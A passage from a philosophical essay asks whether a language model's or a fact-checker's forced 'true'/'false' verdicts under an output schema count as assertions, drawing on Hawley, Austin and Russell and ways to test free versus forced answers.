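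How much reliability a reader loses when a speaker can't decline depends on how often the speaker would have declined. In the earlier memory example, 95% of answers were correct under free report and 68% under forced report. A reader who knows that the speaker couldn't decline can allow for this difference, but other readers will trust the forced answers as if 95% of them were correct.

If a model made the selection, it probably isn't responsible for misleading this second reader, because it had no control over how the website would present its answer and may have had no information about readers. Nadia is harder to excuse, since she knows that people will rely on her verdicts. Hawley mentions that hostages sometimes use a prearranged phrase or crossed fingers to signal that they are speaking under duress, and that the captured crew of the USS Pueblo improvised such signals in North Korea.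 A signal like this makes it easier to justify saying something false, because the audience is less likely to believe it. But the signal needs a channel that the captors don't control, and a two-value field doesn't provide one.

Most of the responsibility therefore falls on whoever knows that the speaker couldn't decline to answer and publishes the verdict without saying so, usually the developer or the website. A note in the developer documentation wouldn't help much, because the people who need it are the ones reading the verdicts. In the grants case, Michael McDonald couldn't have allowed for ChatGPT's yes/no format, since he didn't know that anyone had used ChatGPT.

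If only another program reads the verdict, there may be nobody to mislead. Austin thought that stating something, like warning someone, requires an audience to hear and understand it. On that view, a "true" in a database that nobody has read is not yet a statement by anyone, regardless of what the model or Nadia would have said freely.

### Four cases

The accounts give different results depending on what the speaker would have said without the schema. In each row below, the speaker selects "true". The table assumes that the speaker can make assertions, and the "duress" column assumes that a schema counts as duress.

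| Free reply | Asserting requires being able to decline | "Only because" test | Duress voids assertion | Forced picks are guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "True" (Bergen is in Norway) | Not an assertion | Assertion | Unclear | Guess |
| "I don't know" (Trafalgar Square) | Not an assertion | Not an assertion | Not an assertion | Guess |
| "Probably true" (rain in Bergen) | Not an assertion | Partly an assertion | Not an assertion | Guess, and a good one |
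| "Neither, the question is mistaken" (winged leopards) | Not an assertion | Not an assertion | Not an assertion | Guess that can't be right |

**The speaker would have said "true" anyway.** This speaker is like the third Jones. The first and last accounts deny that the speaker asserts anything, and I think that is a good reason to reject both as general accounts. Hawley deliberately sets such cases aside. In her example, a dictatorship makes everyone praise the landscape, but many citizens find it beautiful and would have said so unprompted. Whether coercion voids their praise depends on whether they speak because of the threat, and her paper doesn't try to settle that.

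When the speaker would have abstained if allowed, all the accounts agree that she doesn't assert the claim. They disagree about why, and the reason affects what would fix the problem. Nadia needs permission to decline if the problem is duress, but if it is that she has no grounds for the claim, permission helps only if she uses it.

**The speaker would have said "probably true".** Nadia picks "true" over "false" because of the rainfall records, but picks it over "probably true" only because the second isn't available. So she endorses only part of what a reader will take from the verdict. Austin says that "France is hexagonal" is a rough description, perhaps good enough for a general but not for a geographer, and that it's pointless to insist on calling it true or false. Readers who know that the website rounds "probably true" up to "true" can likewise take Nadia's verdict as roughly right,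 but it overstates her view to anyone who doesn't know this. If she rounds up 20 forecasts that each have an 85% chance of being right, on average three will turn out wrong, and readers will have seen no sign of doubt about any of them.

**Neither answer fits.** The leopard claim assumes that there are leopards with wings. Austin thinks that a statement about something that doesn't exist, such as the present King of France, is void, like a contract to sell something that has already burnt down. On this view, the schema isn't what makes the verdict void, since Nadia's answer would also have been void if she had freely chosen to say "true". The missing right answer is also a problem for the guess view, because a guess aims at the right answer.

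Bertrand Russell, by contrast, analysed "The present King of France is bald" as claiming, among other things, that there is such a king, which makes it false. If the website uses "false" to cover every claim that isn't true, then "false" is the correct verdict on the claim about the leopards, and Nadia can assert it. The developer can settle this by defining "false" in the prompt. Without a definition, two careful fact-checkers could press different buttons, or press the same button and mean different things by it.

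### Why a run without the schema is imperfect evidence

The natural way to tell which of these cases a logged "true" belongs to is to remove the schema and ask again. This is easy to do with a model, but the new answer doesn't quite show what the model would have said on the original occasion without the schema.

If the software picks tokens at random, there may be no single reply that the model would have given. In the invented run of 100 free replies about Trafalgar Square, the model abstained in 60 and gave a verdict in 40, so we can say only that the model would *probably* have abstained in the case of any one logged "true". Software that draws from all the tokens and redraws when it gets a forbidden one could record whether it redrew for that answer, but a forbidden first token might not have been the start of an abstention.

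Removing the schema also gives the model room to reason before it answers, frees it from having to start with a brace, and may remove a formatting instruction that the provider had added to the prompt. A free reply of "true" after three sentences of working is evidence of what the model says when it can reason in writing first, which isn't quite what we wanted to know. A free abstention can also mislead. The opinion tests showed that a model may decline out of trained habit, so its abstention doesn't show that its forced answer was arbitrary.

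Even if the forced answer matches the model's free reply, it may not be an assertion. The Jones who panicked had already freely decided to do what he then did, and he would have done it without the threat, but his decision played no part in what he did. Similarly, a model might answer "true" in free text because its training data contained the fact, and "true" under the schema because that value came first in the list. Swapping the order of the two values would help to show whether this had happened. If the answer changes to "false", the matching free reply is no reason to count the original "true" as an assertion.
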